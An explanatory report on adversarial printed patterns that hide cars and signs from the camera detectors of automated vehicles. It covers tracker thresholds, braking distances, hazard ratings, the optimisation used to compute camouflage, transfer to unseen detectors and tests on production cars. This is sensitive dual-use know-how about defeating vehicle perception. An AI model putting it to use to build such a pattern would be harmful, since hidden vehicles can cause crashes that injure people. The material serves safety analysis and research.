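# Adversarial Stickers That Hide Vehicles from Self-Driving Cars: The Safety Hazard and the Assurance Needed

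## How a self-driving car detects other vehicles, and when a hidden car is a hazard

An adversarial pattern is a printed design computed to make image-recognition software fail. To a person, the pattern looks like camouflage, static or loud abstract art, and a car that carries it still looks like a car, but the software may not detect it at all. Researchers have made such patterns for traffic signs, clothing and vehicles, as small stickers, larger patches and wraps that cover a vehicle's whole body. The idea reached a wider public in August 2026 when, as TechSpot reported, the security professional Bill Swearingen tested a wrapped Toyota against a surveillance camera at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas.

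A vehicle that steers or brakes by camera could hit a car it fails to detect, whereas a surveillance system that misses a car only loses a record. Predicting whether the vehicle would hit the car is harder than testing whether the pattern hides the car from the software that reads the image, because that software is one stage in a longer chain, and most of the later stages are there to handle errors from earlier ones.

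### From camera frame to brakes

A self-driving car's perception system is the sensors and software it uses to work out what is around it. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the system's work into four stages: sensors take measurements, software filters and aligns them, detection and tracking algorithms interpret them, and the system outputs a list of objects with their positions, velocities and class labels.

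As a self-driving vehicle approaches a stopped car on a main road, its forward camera captures perhaps 20 images, or frames, a second. Each frame goes to the object detector, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. The detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives it a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. Developers have to compromise on this threshold, because a low one makes the vehicle brake for shadows and reflections, while a high one makes it miss distant or half-covered cars. The threshold also helps an attacker, because a pattern only has to lower the car's score, say from 0.9, to just below the threshold for the software to drop the box.

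One missed frame changes little, because the boxes go next to the tracker, the software that links detections across frames and determines when to confirm an object and when to drop it. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates from an object's recent motion where it should appear in the next frame, and match new boxes to those estimates. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) write in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that the tracker creates an entry only after H consecutive frames with a detection, and deletes it only after R consecutive frames without one. *SlowTrack* (2023), which covers an attack that slows a tracker by flooding it with fake objects, relies on the same rule.

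H and R vary considerably between systems. Wang and colleagues give H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, H = 3 and R = 5 for the open-source Autoware.AI, and H = 4 and R = 40 for a tracker from the research literature. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) used an R of 60 and concluded that an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in at least 60 consecutive frames to erase an object already on the list. At 20 frames a second, an R of 6 lasts 0.3 seconds and an R of 60 lasts 3 seconds.

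A pattern's success is usually measured by the miss rate, the share of frames in which the detector fails to find a car that is present. This is less informative than it looks, because the order of the misses matters as well as their number. With H = 4, if the detector repeatedly finds the car in three frames and misses it in the next, the tracker never confirms the car, even though the miss rate is only 25%. With R = 6, a car that the tracker has already confirmed stays on the list if the detector finds it in every sixth frame, a miss rate of 83%. Real misses won't fall in such regular sequences. Wang and colleagues found that earlier work on hiding road objects had reported success frame by frame, without running the rest of the driving software.

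The planner uses the confirmed objects to compute a path and a speed, which a controller converts into throttle, steering and brake commands. If a stopped car in the lane is not among those objects, the planner treats the lane as empty and the vehicle holds its speed.

Some systems separate these steps less cleanly. Some merge several camera views, or camera and lidar data, into one overhead map of the surroundings before they detect anything, and some feed past frames into the network itself. H and R have no exact counterpart in these systems, but the same reasoning applies because any system that combines evidence over time can tolerate short gaps and fail during long ones.

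How long a gap is too long depends on braking. The critical distance is the distance at which braking must begin if the vehicle is to stop before impact. For a stationary obstacle, speed *v* and constant deceleration *a*, it is $d = v^2/(2a)$. Wang and colleagues used two decelerations in their simulations, 3.4 m/s² as a safe value and 6.0 m/s² as the vehicle's maximum. At four speeds the formula gives:

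| Speed | Critical distance at 6.0 m/s² | Critical distance at 3.4 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) | 0.6 m | 1.1 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 36 m |
| 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 75 m | 132 m |

These figures leave out all delays between the first detection and the brakes taking effect. A car travelling at motorway speed covers another 6 m while the system confirms the detection over four frames at 20 frames a second.

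Missed detections matter between the critical distance and the range at which the detector would normally pick up a car. Detections inside the critical distance come too late to prevent the crash, though they may make it less severe, and beyond the normal range the detector would miss any car. If a detector normally picks up a car at 150 m, and the vehicle travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 6.0 m/s², the stretch between is 75 m long and takes 2.5 seconds, or 50 frames, to cross. To keep the stopped car off the list of a tracker with H = 4, the pattern has to prevent four consecutive detections anywhere in those 50 frames.

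### What the other sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of light at each point in its view. The software has to infer from this whether a shape is a car and how far away it is. Cameras provide more information than any other sensor about what an object is, but they depend on lighting, weather and a clear view.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives distance and shape directly. It works in the dark, but the points grow sparse at long range, and heavy rain, fog or snow can degrade them.

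Radar works like lidar but uses radio waves, and it measures distance, direction and speed. It has a longer range than lidar and works in bad weather, but its resolution is coarse, so it may detect a large object 80 m ahead without identifying it. Many vehicles also have ultrasonic sensors, which measure distances of up to a few metres for parking.

A printed sticker changes a car's colour but not its shape or metal, so a pattern designed to fool a camera would probably have little effect on lidar or radar. Makers that fit several kinds of sensor do so partly for redundancy, so that if one sensor misses an object, another should still detect it. How much redundancy they get depends on how the software combines the sensors' data. Gupta and Passerone distinguish early fusion, which merges raw data, mid-level fusion, which merges features that networks have extracted from the data, and late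 fusion, which compares the results each sensor's software has reached separately. Late fusion makes it easier to check the sensors against each other. When the data is merged earlier, a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation before the software has checked it.

A car with an adversarial pattern could encounter self-driving systems that use very different sensors. In their overview, Gupta and Passerone list, as indicative counts, 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars for the sixth generation of Waymo's robotaxi system, and 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar for Tesla. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, keeps a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem independent of each other.

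### Who is supposed to be watching the road

The standard scale of driving automation, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the vehicle drives itself everywhere and in all conditions). For a hidden car, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a vehicle has driver assistance, which may steer and brake at the same time, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for noticing what it misses. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has a self-driving system, which drives without a supervising human within stated conditions, for example on motorways or inside a mapped city. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over after an alert, while a Level 4 robotaxi needs no one to do so.

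People can still see a car that carries an adversarial pattern, so an attentive driver is a real check on driver assistance, perhaps the best one available. Level 3 automation may lack this check, because the person in the driver's seat can be reading until the system issues an alert to take over, and the system won't issue an alert for a car it hasn't detected.

Automatic emergency braking works alongside the self-driving system and brakes when a collision is imminent. Many cars with no other automation have it, and in some vehicles it has its own sensor. Whether it helps when a vehicle is hidden depends on which sensor it uses. If it uses the same camera and detector as the self-driving system, it will miss the same vehicles.

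### Hiding a car, and other ways to attack perception

A hiding attack uses an adversarial pattern to make the detector report no object where there is one. (Wang and colleagues call this object evasion, and apply the term to stop signs and pedestrians too.) An attack that does this counts as a hiding attack whatever its pattern looks like. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) deals with a more demanding version, in which the altered car must also look unremarkable to people. Hitting an undetected car is just as dangerous if its wrap is garish, so stealth matters for safety only because police and other drivers would find a garish car easier to spot and report.

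Misclassification, in which the detector finds an object but gives it the wrong class, is often a milder failure than missing the object. Gupta and Passerone cite ShapeShifter, an attack that made a detector report stop signs as something else. This is as bad as hiding the sign, because a stop sign works only if it is recognized as one. But a detector that labels a hatchback "van" or even "bus" still reports a large object in the lane, and the planner will brake for it. Mislabeling a car becomes dangerous only if the label names something a vehicle may drive over or through.

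Attacks can also make a car detect objects that aren't there. The survey describes road posters that make a camera-based detector report an obstacle on empty tarmac, and electronic displays that show phantom pedestrians or cars. The danger is that the car stops suddenly with traffic behind it. A developer can suppress phantoms by making the system require more evidence before it reports an obstacle, but this makes real vehicles easier to hide.

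Other attacks target the sensor itself. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) addresses defences against lasers aimed at a vehicle's camera to create misleading patterns in its images. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) summarises an attack by researchers from Munich in which tape over a vehicle's own lidar or camera distorts its measurements. These attacks require someone to put tape on the victim's vehicle or keep a laser on its camera. A printed pattern requires neither contact with the victim's vehicle nor electronics, and it affects any susceptible vehicle that comes up behind it. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for a printed patch, medium for an attack on lidar with a calibrated laser, and medium to high for an attack on radar with radio equipment.

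That rating covers only the use of a pattern. How an attacker makes one depends on what they know about the detector. With full access to its neural network ("white-box" access), an attacker can calculate how each small change of colour would alter the confidence score and use an optimisation procedure to find changes that lower it. The procedure also simulates different distances, angles and lighting, because a pattern that works from only one spot is useless on a road.

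An attacker without that access (a "black-box" attack) has two options. One is trial and error, which means showing the detector a design, reading its output, changing the design, and repeating. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, TechSpot's source, about a system that adjusts its patterns after every failure, and he says it has run about 31 million tests against 11 open-source detectors. This method requires a detector that the attacker can query millions of times, which is not possible with the computer in someone else's car. The other option is to rely on transfer, which is when a pattern computed against one detector also works on another. Detectors trained on similar pictures may share weaknesses, so transfer happens, but not reliably. According to Fast Company Middle East, Swearingen's main difficulty is that a design that beats one model often fails against several others. *Towards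 Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by computing one camouflage against several detectors together.

In ordinary traffic, the hazard depends almost entirely on transfer, which is whether a pattern designed to fool one detector also fools others. This is because the driver of a patterned car cannot choose which vehicles follow it or which software they run.

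### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use the words *harm*, *risk* and *safety* more narrowly than most people do. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean course page that reproduces definitions from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health, so a crumpled wing alone does not count. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and *safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

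In general, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm. ISO 26262 narrows this to a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and the standard's vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), limits its scope in the same way. It is doubtful that a hidden car creates a hazard under the narrow definition, because the camera works, the network computes what its training has determined, and no part has broken. The general definition fits much better, and it is the one to use for a system that has no fault but still misses a car. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) explains that a companion approach, "safety of the intended functionality", deals with such limits. Strictly, the hazard is a vehicle that doesn't brake for a car in its path, and the sticker's pattern triggers it.

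The size of a hazard depends on the situation, so engineers consider the two together and call the pair a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that fail in the dark on a winding country road. Engineers rate each event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often vehicles are in the situation where the harm could occur. Controllability is whether the people involved could act in time to avoid injury. Together, the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, with D the most stringent, which determines how much care the developer must take. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a function that keeps a car in its lane.

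A car with an adversarial pattern that has broken down in a live motorway lane is a hazard when another vehicle approaches from behind at 30 m/s. Severity is at the top of the scale for the people in both cars, who may include whoever applied the pattern. Controllability depends on who is driving the approaching vehicle. An attentive driver supervising driver assistance has several seconds to see the stopped car and brake. Passengers in a robotaxi have no brake pedal, and the occupants of the stopped car can do little but get out. Exposure is low because few journeys meet a stopped car in a live lane, and very few could meet one with a working adversarial pattern. Any dispute about the importance of this hazard is therefore about exposure.

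Hiding every car in a car park from the detector could lead to a large repair bill but hardly any hazard. If patterned cars were common, exposure would be at its highest, because vehicles pass parked cars on almost every trip. But a vehicle at 10 km/h stops within about a metre, ultrasonic sensors cover that distance, and a failure would probably only dent a door, which doesn't count as harm. A person loading the boot would change the rating, although the detector may well still report the person because the pattern is on the car.

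The hardest case to classify is one in which the camera misses a patterned car ahead but the radar still detects it. If the software brakes on a radar detection alone, the vehicle stops, and the camera's failure remains a perception error that harms no one. But radar also detects bridges, signs and metal plates in the road, so a developer who wants to avoid needless emergency stops may require the camera to confirm a stationary object before the vehicle brakes hard for it. Under that rule, the vehicle can hit the patterned car even if the radar measures it correctly in every sweep. Classifying the case therefore requires knowing how the software handles conflicting sensor data, not only which sensors the vehicle has.

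### The argument in four premises

The claim that hidden cars endanger traffic shared with automated vehicles needs all of the following to be true:

1. A printed pattern can hide a real car from a detector that the attacker did not build.
2. The misses last long enough, at the distances that matter, to cause a crash.
3. No other sensor or check catches the car.
4. Such cars are met often enough to matter.

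If printed patterns fail on real cars, or work only against a detector whose internals the attacker knows, then hidden cars are not a practical hazard for most traffic. In the second case, vehicles that run a published detector would still be exposed, since anyone can study it. Much of the evidence comes from tests on objects smaller than a real car. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reports success rates of about 66 to 73% in its physical tests, depending on the family of detector, but the target was a 1:18 scale model.

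A pattern can also fool the detector but do no damage on the road, if the detector still recognizes the vehicle in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to register it. The car then brakes later and harder. In simulated drives at 25 to 35 mph, Wang and colleagues found that a printed attack with an average success rate of 71% against the detector never made the vehicle run a stop sign. When they redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance, many of the simulated vehicles did run it. The tracker's tolerance of missed detections therefore protects more against existing patterns than against those someone could design.

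If another sensor or an attentive driver reliably detects the hidden car, the crash does not happen, so the hazard is mostly limited to vehicles without such a check. Some risk remains for the others, because a vehicle that has lost its camera detection and is braking on radar alone has no backup if another fault occurs, and probably shows no warning light. The premise that nothing else will detect the hidden car also depends on the vehicle more than any other premise does. It may be false for a robotaxi with late fusion and true for a camera-only car.

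If almost nobody ever meets a hidden car, the hazard is real but the risk is small, because risk includes probability. A maker could then reasonably work on other problems first. But estimates of exposure usually assume that situations such as rain or a dark road occur at a certain rate, whether or not the vehicle handles them well. That assumption may not hold for hidden cars. Someone who intends a collision picks the place and the hour because the vehicle handles them badly, and a privacy wrap that becomes fashionable could change how often hidden cars appear within a season.

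## Whether a printed pattern can hide a real car from a camera

As a self-driving vehicle approaches a wrapped car, its camera's image of the car changes in every frame. The car grows from a few dozen pixels to most of the picture, the sun may come out, and a bend in the road may bring the car's doors into view. The printed pattern stays the same, so a design that hides the car in one frame may do nothing in the next. Most research since 2017 has tried to find a single design that works across many such images, first on stop signs and then on cars.

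### Computing a pattern

The designer needs a detector whose network they can inspect. This can be the target itself or a surrogate, a published detector that they hope resembles the target. They then search for the design that gives the object the lowest confidence score on average, over all the conditions in which a camera might meet it. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, state this search as a formula, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, use one with a term for what a printer can reproduce. Combined and simplified, the two come to

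$$\min_{T}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,S\big(R(T,c)\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,P(T)$$

*T* is the design, and *c* is one set of conditions, such as a car 12 m away, seen from the left rear under a low sun. The software draws *c* at random from *C*, the range of conditions. *R*(*T*, *c*) is the image a camera would record of the object with design *T* under conditions *c*. *S* is the score the detector gives the object in that image, and 𝔼 means the average over many draws. *P*(*T*) grows as the design uses more colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets how heavily this counts. The goal is a design that makes the detector's score, averaged over distances, angles and lighting, as low as possible while avoiding colours that won't print.

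The optimisation runs for many thousands of rounds. In each round, the software draws a new batch of conditions and adjusts the colours to lower the score on the resulting images. These conditions can include manufacturing errors. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, a 2024 paper from the CVPR computer-vision conference, Zhu, Liu and colleagues randomly varied the outline and position of their stickers during the search so that the result would tolerate imprecise cutting and sticking.

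A single score *S* simplifies a detector's output. YOLO v2, the detector Eykholt and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805 candidate boxes per frame. One box above the threshold is enough to reveal the object, so Eykholt and colleagues defined *S* as the highest probability of a stop sign in any box. If that probability is below the threshold, all the others are too. The grid also partly explains why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. As an object moves across the image, different cells become responsible for detecting it, and the pattern has to fool each of them in turn.

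Minimising the average score can leave a car on the road detectable from some directions. Suppose one design gives a car scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 from four directions, and another gives it 0.4 from all four. Minimising the average favours the first design (0.375 against 0.4). But if the detection threshold is 0.5, the first design leaves the car detectable from one direction, while the second hides it from all four.

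The result also depends on how well *C* and *R* match the real world. If *C* covers distances of 5 to 20 m, the calculation does not favour a design that works at 80 m. If *R* leaves out wet paint and headlight glare, the design may fail on a rainy night.

### The dispute over distance and angle

In 2017 it was unclear whether any pattern would keep working as a camera approached. That July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance and angle would defeat such attacks. They computed patterns for individual photographs of stop signs, without averaging over distances, and printed them on A4 paper. They photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which for a sign that small corresponds to a few metres from a real one. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of the prints with the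 most effective pattern. At 1.5 m the attack had almost no effect, as YOLO detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the patterned ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed this to resolution. A camera close to the print records the fine detail the attack depends on, but a camera further away blurs it. They concluded that a car approaching an altered sign would classify it correctly in most frames. They also asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that worked in most viewing conditions, and thought that if nobody could, adversarial patterns might be just a curiosity.

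The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. At 1.5 m the detector missed 72% of the clean prints, so a pattern could hide few more. One pattern became more effective with distance. Lu and colleagues computed it against a sign classifier, and its texture was coarser than the others. YOLO detected 47% of these prints at 0.5 m and 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean ones. The fine patterns lost their effect with distance but this coarse one did not, which suggests that a designer who accounts for distance when computing a pattern should get a coarse one that still works farther away.

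The argument continued for the rest of the year. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made the sceptical case again. In December, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) described a video in which YOLO v2 detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late to brake. That same month, three of the four sceptics changed their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. Some of the patterns worked as physical objects. The researchers said it was surprising that such patterns exist, and noted that the alterations had to be large.

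Eykholt and colleagues gave the fullest answer in 2018. They designed patterns to work on average across different distances, positions and perspectives, then tested them on a real stop sign, both as stickers and as a poster covering the whole sign. In the laboratory, the YOLO v2 detector missed the sign in about 85% of video frames with either version. Outdoors, it missed the poster in 72.5% of frames and the stickers in 63.5%. The tests covered distances only up to 30 feet (9 m), which is less than a car needs to stop from 30 mph.

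A later measurement covers more of the approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, come from the group that ran the simulated drives at stop signs. They rebuilt the sticker attack and measured it outdoors against YOLO v2 in steps of 5 m:

| Distance to the sign | Share of frames in which the stickers hid it |
| --- | --- |
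| 0–5 m | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% |

The average is 56.8%, but the attack's results are uneven. Some of the misses beyond 20 m may have little to do with the stickers, since a small, distant sign is hard to detect anyway.

Later work showed that, contrary to Lu and colleagues' general claim, one fixed design can fool a detector from many distances and angles if the designer allowed for them. Their narrower observation that a given pattern works much better at some distances than at others still holds.

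### From a flat sign to a car body

A stop sign is flat and faces the traffic, so software can predict how a sticker on it will look from another position by stretching and shrinking a flat picture. A car has curved panels that catch the light differently, and a camera may see it from behind, from the side or across a junction. Each view shows a different part of the design and distorts it differently. The windows, wheels, lights and number plates have to stay as they are, so the detector can always use some unaltered parts of the car.

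The main technical obstacle was *R*, the step that turns a design into an image. A driving simulator can render a car in any paint, but ordinary renderers don't calculate how the image would change if the paint changed slightly, which the search requires. Lou and colleagues trace how successive methods dealt with this problem. CAMOU, one of the earliest, trained a second neural network to imitate the renderer. Another early method avoided the calculation by using a genetic algorithm, which tries many designs in a simulator, keeps the best and recombines them.

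Later methods replaced the renderer. FCA (2022) used a differentiable renderer, which calculates how changes to the paint alter the picture. It also covered the whole car body with the pattern so that it would still work from far away or when part of the car was out of sight. DTA (2022) trained a neural renderer to produce more realistic images. ACTIVE (2023) projected the pattern onto the body from three directions, which makes it less dependent on the shape of a particular car model.

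All of these worked from simulated cars in simulated streets. R-PGA, which Lou and colleagues published in March 2026, can start from photographs of a real car. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds an object from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. In the standard version, each blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, which is how the technique records highlights and shadows. When the group used that version for an earlier attack, the search produced a different pattern for each viewpoint, which no paint can do. R-PGA therefore stores the surface colour separately from the light that falls on it, and the search can alter only the surface colour. The designer can then change the lighting and check the same paint at noon, at dusk or in fog.

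R-PGA also addresses the problem with averages. Lou and colleagues found that the failures of three earlier camouflages clustered at the same viewing angles, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpatterned parts. Their software records the conditions in which the detector still finds the car and samples those conditions more often. In simulation, this helped somewhat less than separating paint from light did.

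### What the vehicle studies measured

Zhu and colleagues report the share of images in which the detector missed the car. The other studies report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or places its boxes badly. An AP of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that the detector missed 72% of the cars, though a large fall in AP on pictures of a single car mostly reflects misses. The table's figures for FCA, DTA and ACTIVE come from Lou and colleagues, who reran these methods to compare them with their own.

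| Study | Detector | Object | View, distances and angles | Result with the pattern (without it) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, real cars | Faster R-CNN on thermal images | Two full-size Mercedes A200L | Ground; camera 1–2 m high, various distances and angles in car parks | Missed in 91.5% of images (0.7%) |
| Zhu and colleagues, scale model | Same | 1:24 model | All round, from level to directly overhead | Missed in 84.9% (19.1%) |
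| Zhu and colleagues, rendered | Same | Computer model | 1–8 m, all round, level to overhead | Missed in 96.3% (2.1%) |
| Lou and colleagues, scale model | YOLOv3 | 1:24 Audi Q5 | 20–50 cm, all round, 30° and 60° above level | AP 0.28 (0.91) |
| ACTIVE, scale model | YOLOv3 | Same | Same | AP 0.33 (0.91) |
| DTA, scale model | YOLOv3 | Same | Same | AP 0.83 (0.91) |
| Lou and colleagues, simulator | YOLOv3 | Simulated car | 5–20 m, all round, level to overhead | AP 0.02 (0.53) |
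| FCA, simulator | YOLOv3 | Same | Same | AP 0.50 (0.53) |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, COCO pictures | Faster R-CNN | Vehicles in digitally edited photographs | Ground; whatever the photographs show | AP 0.15–0.17 (0.86) |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, LINZ pictures | Faster R-CNN | Cars in digitally edited aerial photographs | Overhead | AP 0.18–0.28 (0.98) |

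Only the first row concerns full-size cars on real ground, and its stickers are made for thermal cameras, which record heat radiation instead of visible light. Some vehicles carry these cameras to detect people and animals at night. Zhu and colleagues used thin aluminium film, which gives off much less heat radiation than car paint and so appears dark in a thermal image. On a sunny day, they filmed a black car and a white car with adversarial stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with no stickers, and took 3,688 images from the videos. The random stickers hid the cars in only 6.2% of images, so the effect depended on the computed shapes of the adversarial stickers. After the engines had been off for an hour, the adversarial stickers still hid the cars in 88.4% of images.

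The thermal sticker test by Zhu and colleagues is good evidence that a fixed design on a real car body can fool a detector from many sides, and the camera stood at about the height of one behind a windscreen. But it is weaker evidence about printed patterns than the miss rate suggests. A thermal sticker needs only an outline, because the film has a nearly uniform shade, whereas a printed wrap has to reproduce many colours and keep working as sunlight, shade and street lamps alter them. The researchers also had full access to the detector, and the cars were stationary in car parks.

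The physical tests in visible light used toy cars. Lou and colleagues placed the camera 20 to 50 cm from a 1:24 scale model, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 m from a full-size car. The camera angles are a bigger problem. A camera 12 m from a car and 30° above level is 6 m higher than the car, and at 60° it is more than 10 m higher. Street cameras are mounted at such heights. A camera behind a windscreen has an almost horizontal view of the car ahead, mainly of its boot lid, bumper, rear window and lights. The simulator tests include level views, but average the results with those from higher angles, up to directly overhead.

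Zhu and colleagues tried the same method on toy cars and real ones, which helps show how well toys can stand in for cars. The stickers worked slightly better on the real cars. But the detector missed the bare toy in 19% of images and the bare real car in under 1%, so part of any miss rate on a toy comes from the toy itself. The simulator has a similar weakness. YOLOv3 reached an AP of only 0.53 on the unpatterned simulated car, in images that included darkness, fog and overhead views, and a pattern can more easily hide a car that the detector already has trouble detecting.

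A design can also lose most of its effect when it moves from simulation to print. DTA lowered YOLOv3's score from 0.53 to 0.35 in the simulator, but only from 0.91 to 0.83 on the toy car, and it had practically no effect in low light. With R-PGA, the score was 0.02 in the simulator and 0.28 in print. These figures may understate DTA's effect, because reruns of rival methods tend to favor the new method, in this case R-PGA. They still make it risky to assume that a design that works in simulation will work physically.

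*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* is weaker evidence that a printed pattern can hide a real car than its AP figures suggest. Its software repaints the vehicle in a photograph to match either the immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or a building. It creates a new design for each photograph, whereas a real car has the same design in every view. The COCO test pictures also include aeroplanes and boats. For a physical test, the researchers projected the repainted images onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but projecting from one direction avoids the curved panels and changing angles that make cars difficult. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't model geometry, materials or viewpoint. Its contribution is to show that a pattern can lower a detector's score without being garish.

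### Detectors the designer has not seen

In nearly all the tests so far, the designer had access to the detector that the pattern was meant to fool. To hide a car in traffic, the pattern would have to fool detectors it wasn't designed against, which is called transfer.

A pattern computed against one research detector often works against others. Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage against YOLOv3 and tested it in the simulator on five other detectors. AP fell below 0.06 for four of them and from 0.73 to 0.25 for the fifth, PVT. Zhu and colleagues tested their thermal design on six further detectors, which missed the car in 73% to 96% of rendered images, though one of the six had missed the bare car in a quarter of them. The repainted photographs computed against Faster R-CNN also lowered the AP of YOLOv8 on the COCO pictures from 0.91 to 0.39.

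Printed patterns designed to fool one detector seem less likely to fool another outdoors than in the laboratory. Eykholt and colleagues designed a stop-sign poster to fool YOLO v2, then tested it on Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 86% of frames in the laboratory but only 40% outdoors.

Transfer also weakened when the target differed more from the surrogate. Lou and colleagues found their camouflage much less effective against DINO and GLIP, which they describe as vision foundation models, than against older detectors. DINO's AP fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. The six detectors in the main test were all trained on the same public image dataset, COCO, which probably made transfer between them easier. A car maker trains its detector on its own recordings, and nobody outside the company knows how closely that detector resembles YOLOv3.

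### Sign attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues used traffic signs to test whether attacks transfer to production cars. They borrowed or rented four cars of model year 2023 or 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States, and agreed with the makers not to reveal which results belonged to which car. They rebuilt three published attacks that had already transferred between research detectors, computed each against two surrogate models, and printed the six resulting versions as stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there are five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations when each is matched with all six versions.

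The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign at 5 mph from about 50 m away, three times per combination, and the researchers noted whether the sign appeared on the car's display when it should. The cars could not have relied on map data, because the signs were there only for the test. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any of the three runs, and in the other two they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and neither attack worked against its recognition of speed-limit signs. One of the successful attacks had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper, so this production car was easier to fool than the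 research detectors.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a design they call spatial memorization explains much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. With such a memory, a car needs to recognise a sign only once during the approach, and the stickers have to work at every moment when it might do so. If the approach has *m* intervals, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and the stickers succeed in a share $f_j$ of frames in interval *j*, the estimated success of the whole attack is

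$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An attack that succeeds in 80% of frames in each of five intervals succeeds in all five in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of approaches. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the stop-sign stickers whose results by distance appear above, the 56.8% success rate fell to 6.6%, averaged over several speeds. The formula treats the intervals as independent, but stickers that have just worked will probably work in the next second too, so the true drop may be smaller.

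Memory cannot fully explain the results. The car without memory, which recognises only stop signs, resisted all six versions of the attack, and the car fooled by two of them has memory. For the car without memory, at least, the attack more likely failed because patterns computed against public detectors didn't transfer to the manufacturer's network. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and don't identify the others, because they could not inspect the systems.

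The slow approach may also have made the attacks look less effective than they would be in traffic. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, and at 35 mph about 3 seconds. The slower car has seven times as long to recognise the sign, and if it remembers signs it has seen, it needs to recognise this one only once. The researchers chose 5 mph for safety, but their formula implies that hiding a sign gets easier as speed rises.

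### How far the result carries over to cars

Patterns meant to hide cars probably fail to transfer too. Someone who wraps a car knows no more about the detectors in the cars behind it than Wang and colleagues knew about those in their four test cars. Makers also have more reason to train and test on vehicles than on stop signs, because a driving system encounters thousands of cars for every stop sign and has to react to most of them. Production systems are therefore probably at least as good at recognising cars as signs.

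Remembering earlier detections protects less well against hidden cars than against hidden signs. A sign doesn't move, so the software can safely keep it on record until the car has passed it. A car ahead may drive off, and a system that remembered it for a minute would then brake for an empty lane. Wang and colleagues note that trackers typically hold a lost object for less than three seconds. A single early detection, which would defeat an attack on a sign for the rest of the approach, may therefore defeat an attack on a car only briefly.

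A full wrap gives the designer several square metres for the pattern, compared with a few strips on a sign, and a large, coarse pattern remains visible to a camera from farther away than a small one. But a car also gives the detector more cues than a sign does, including the wheels, glass, lights and the shadow underneath.

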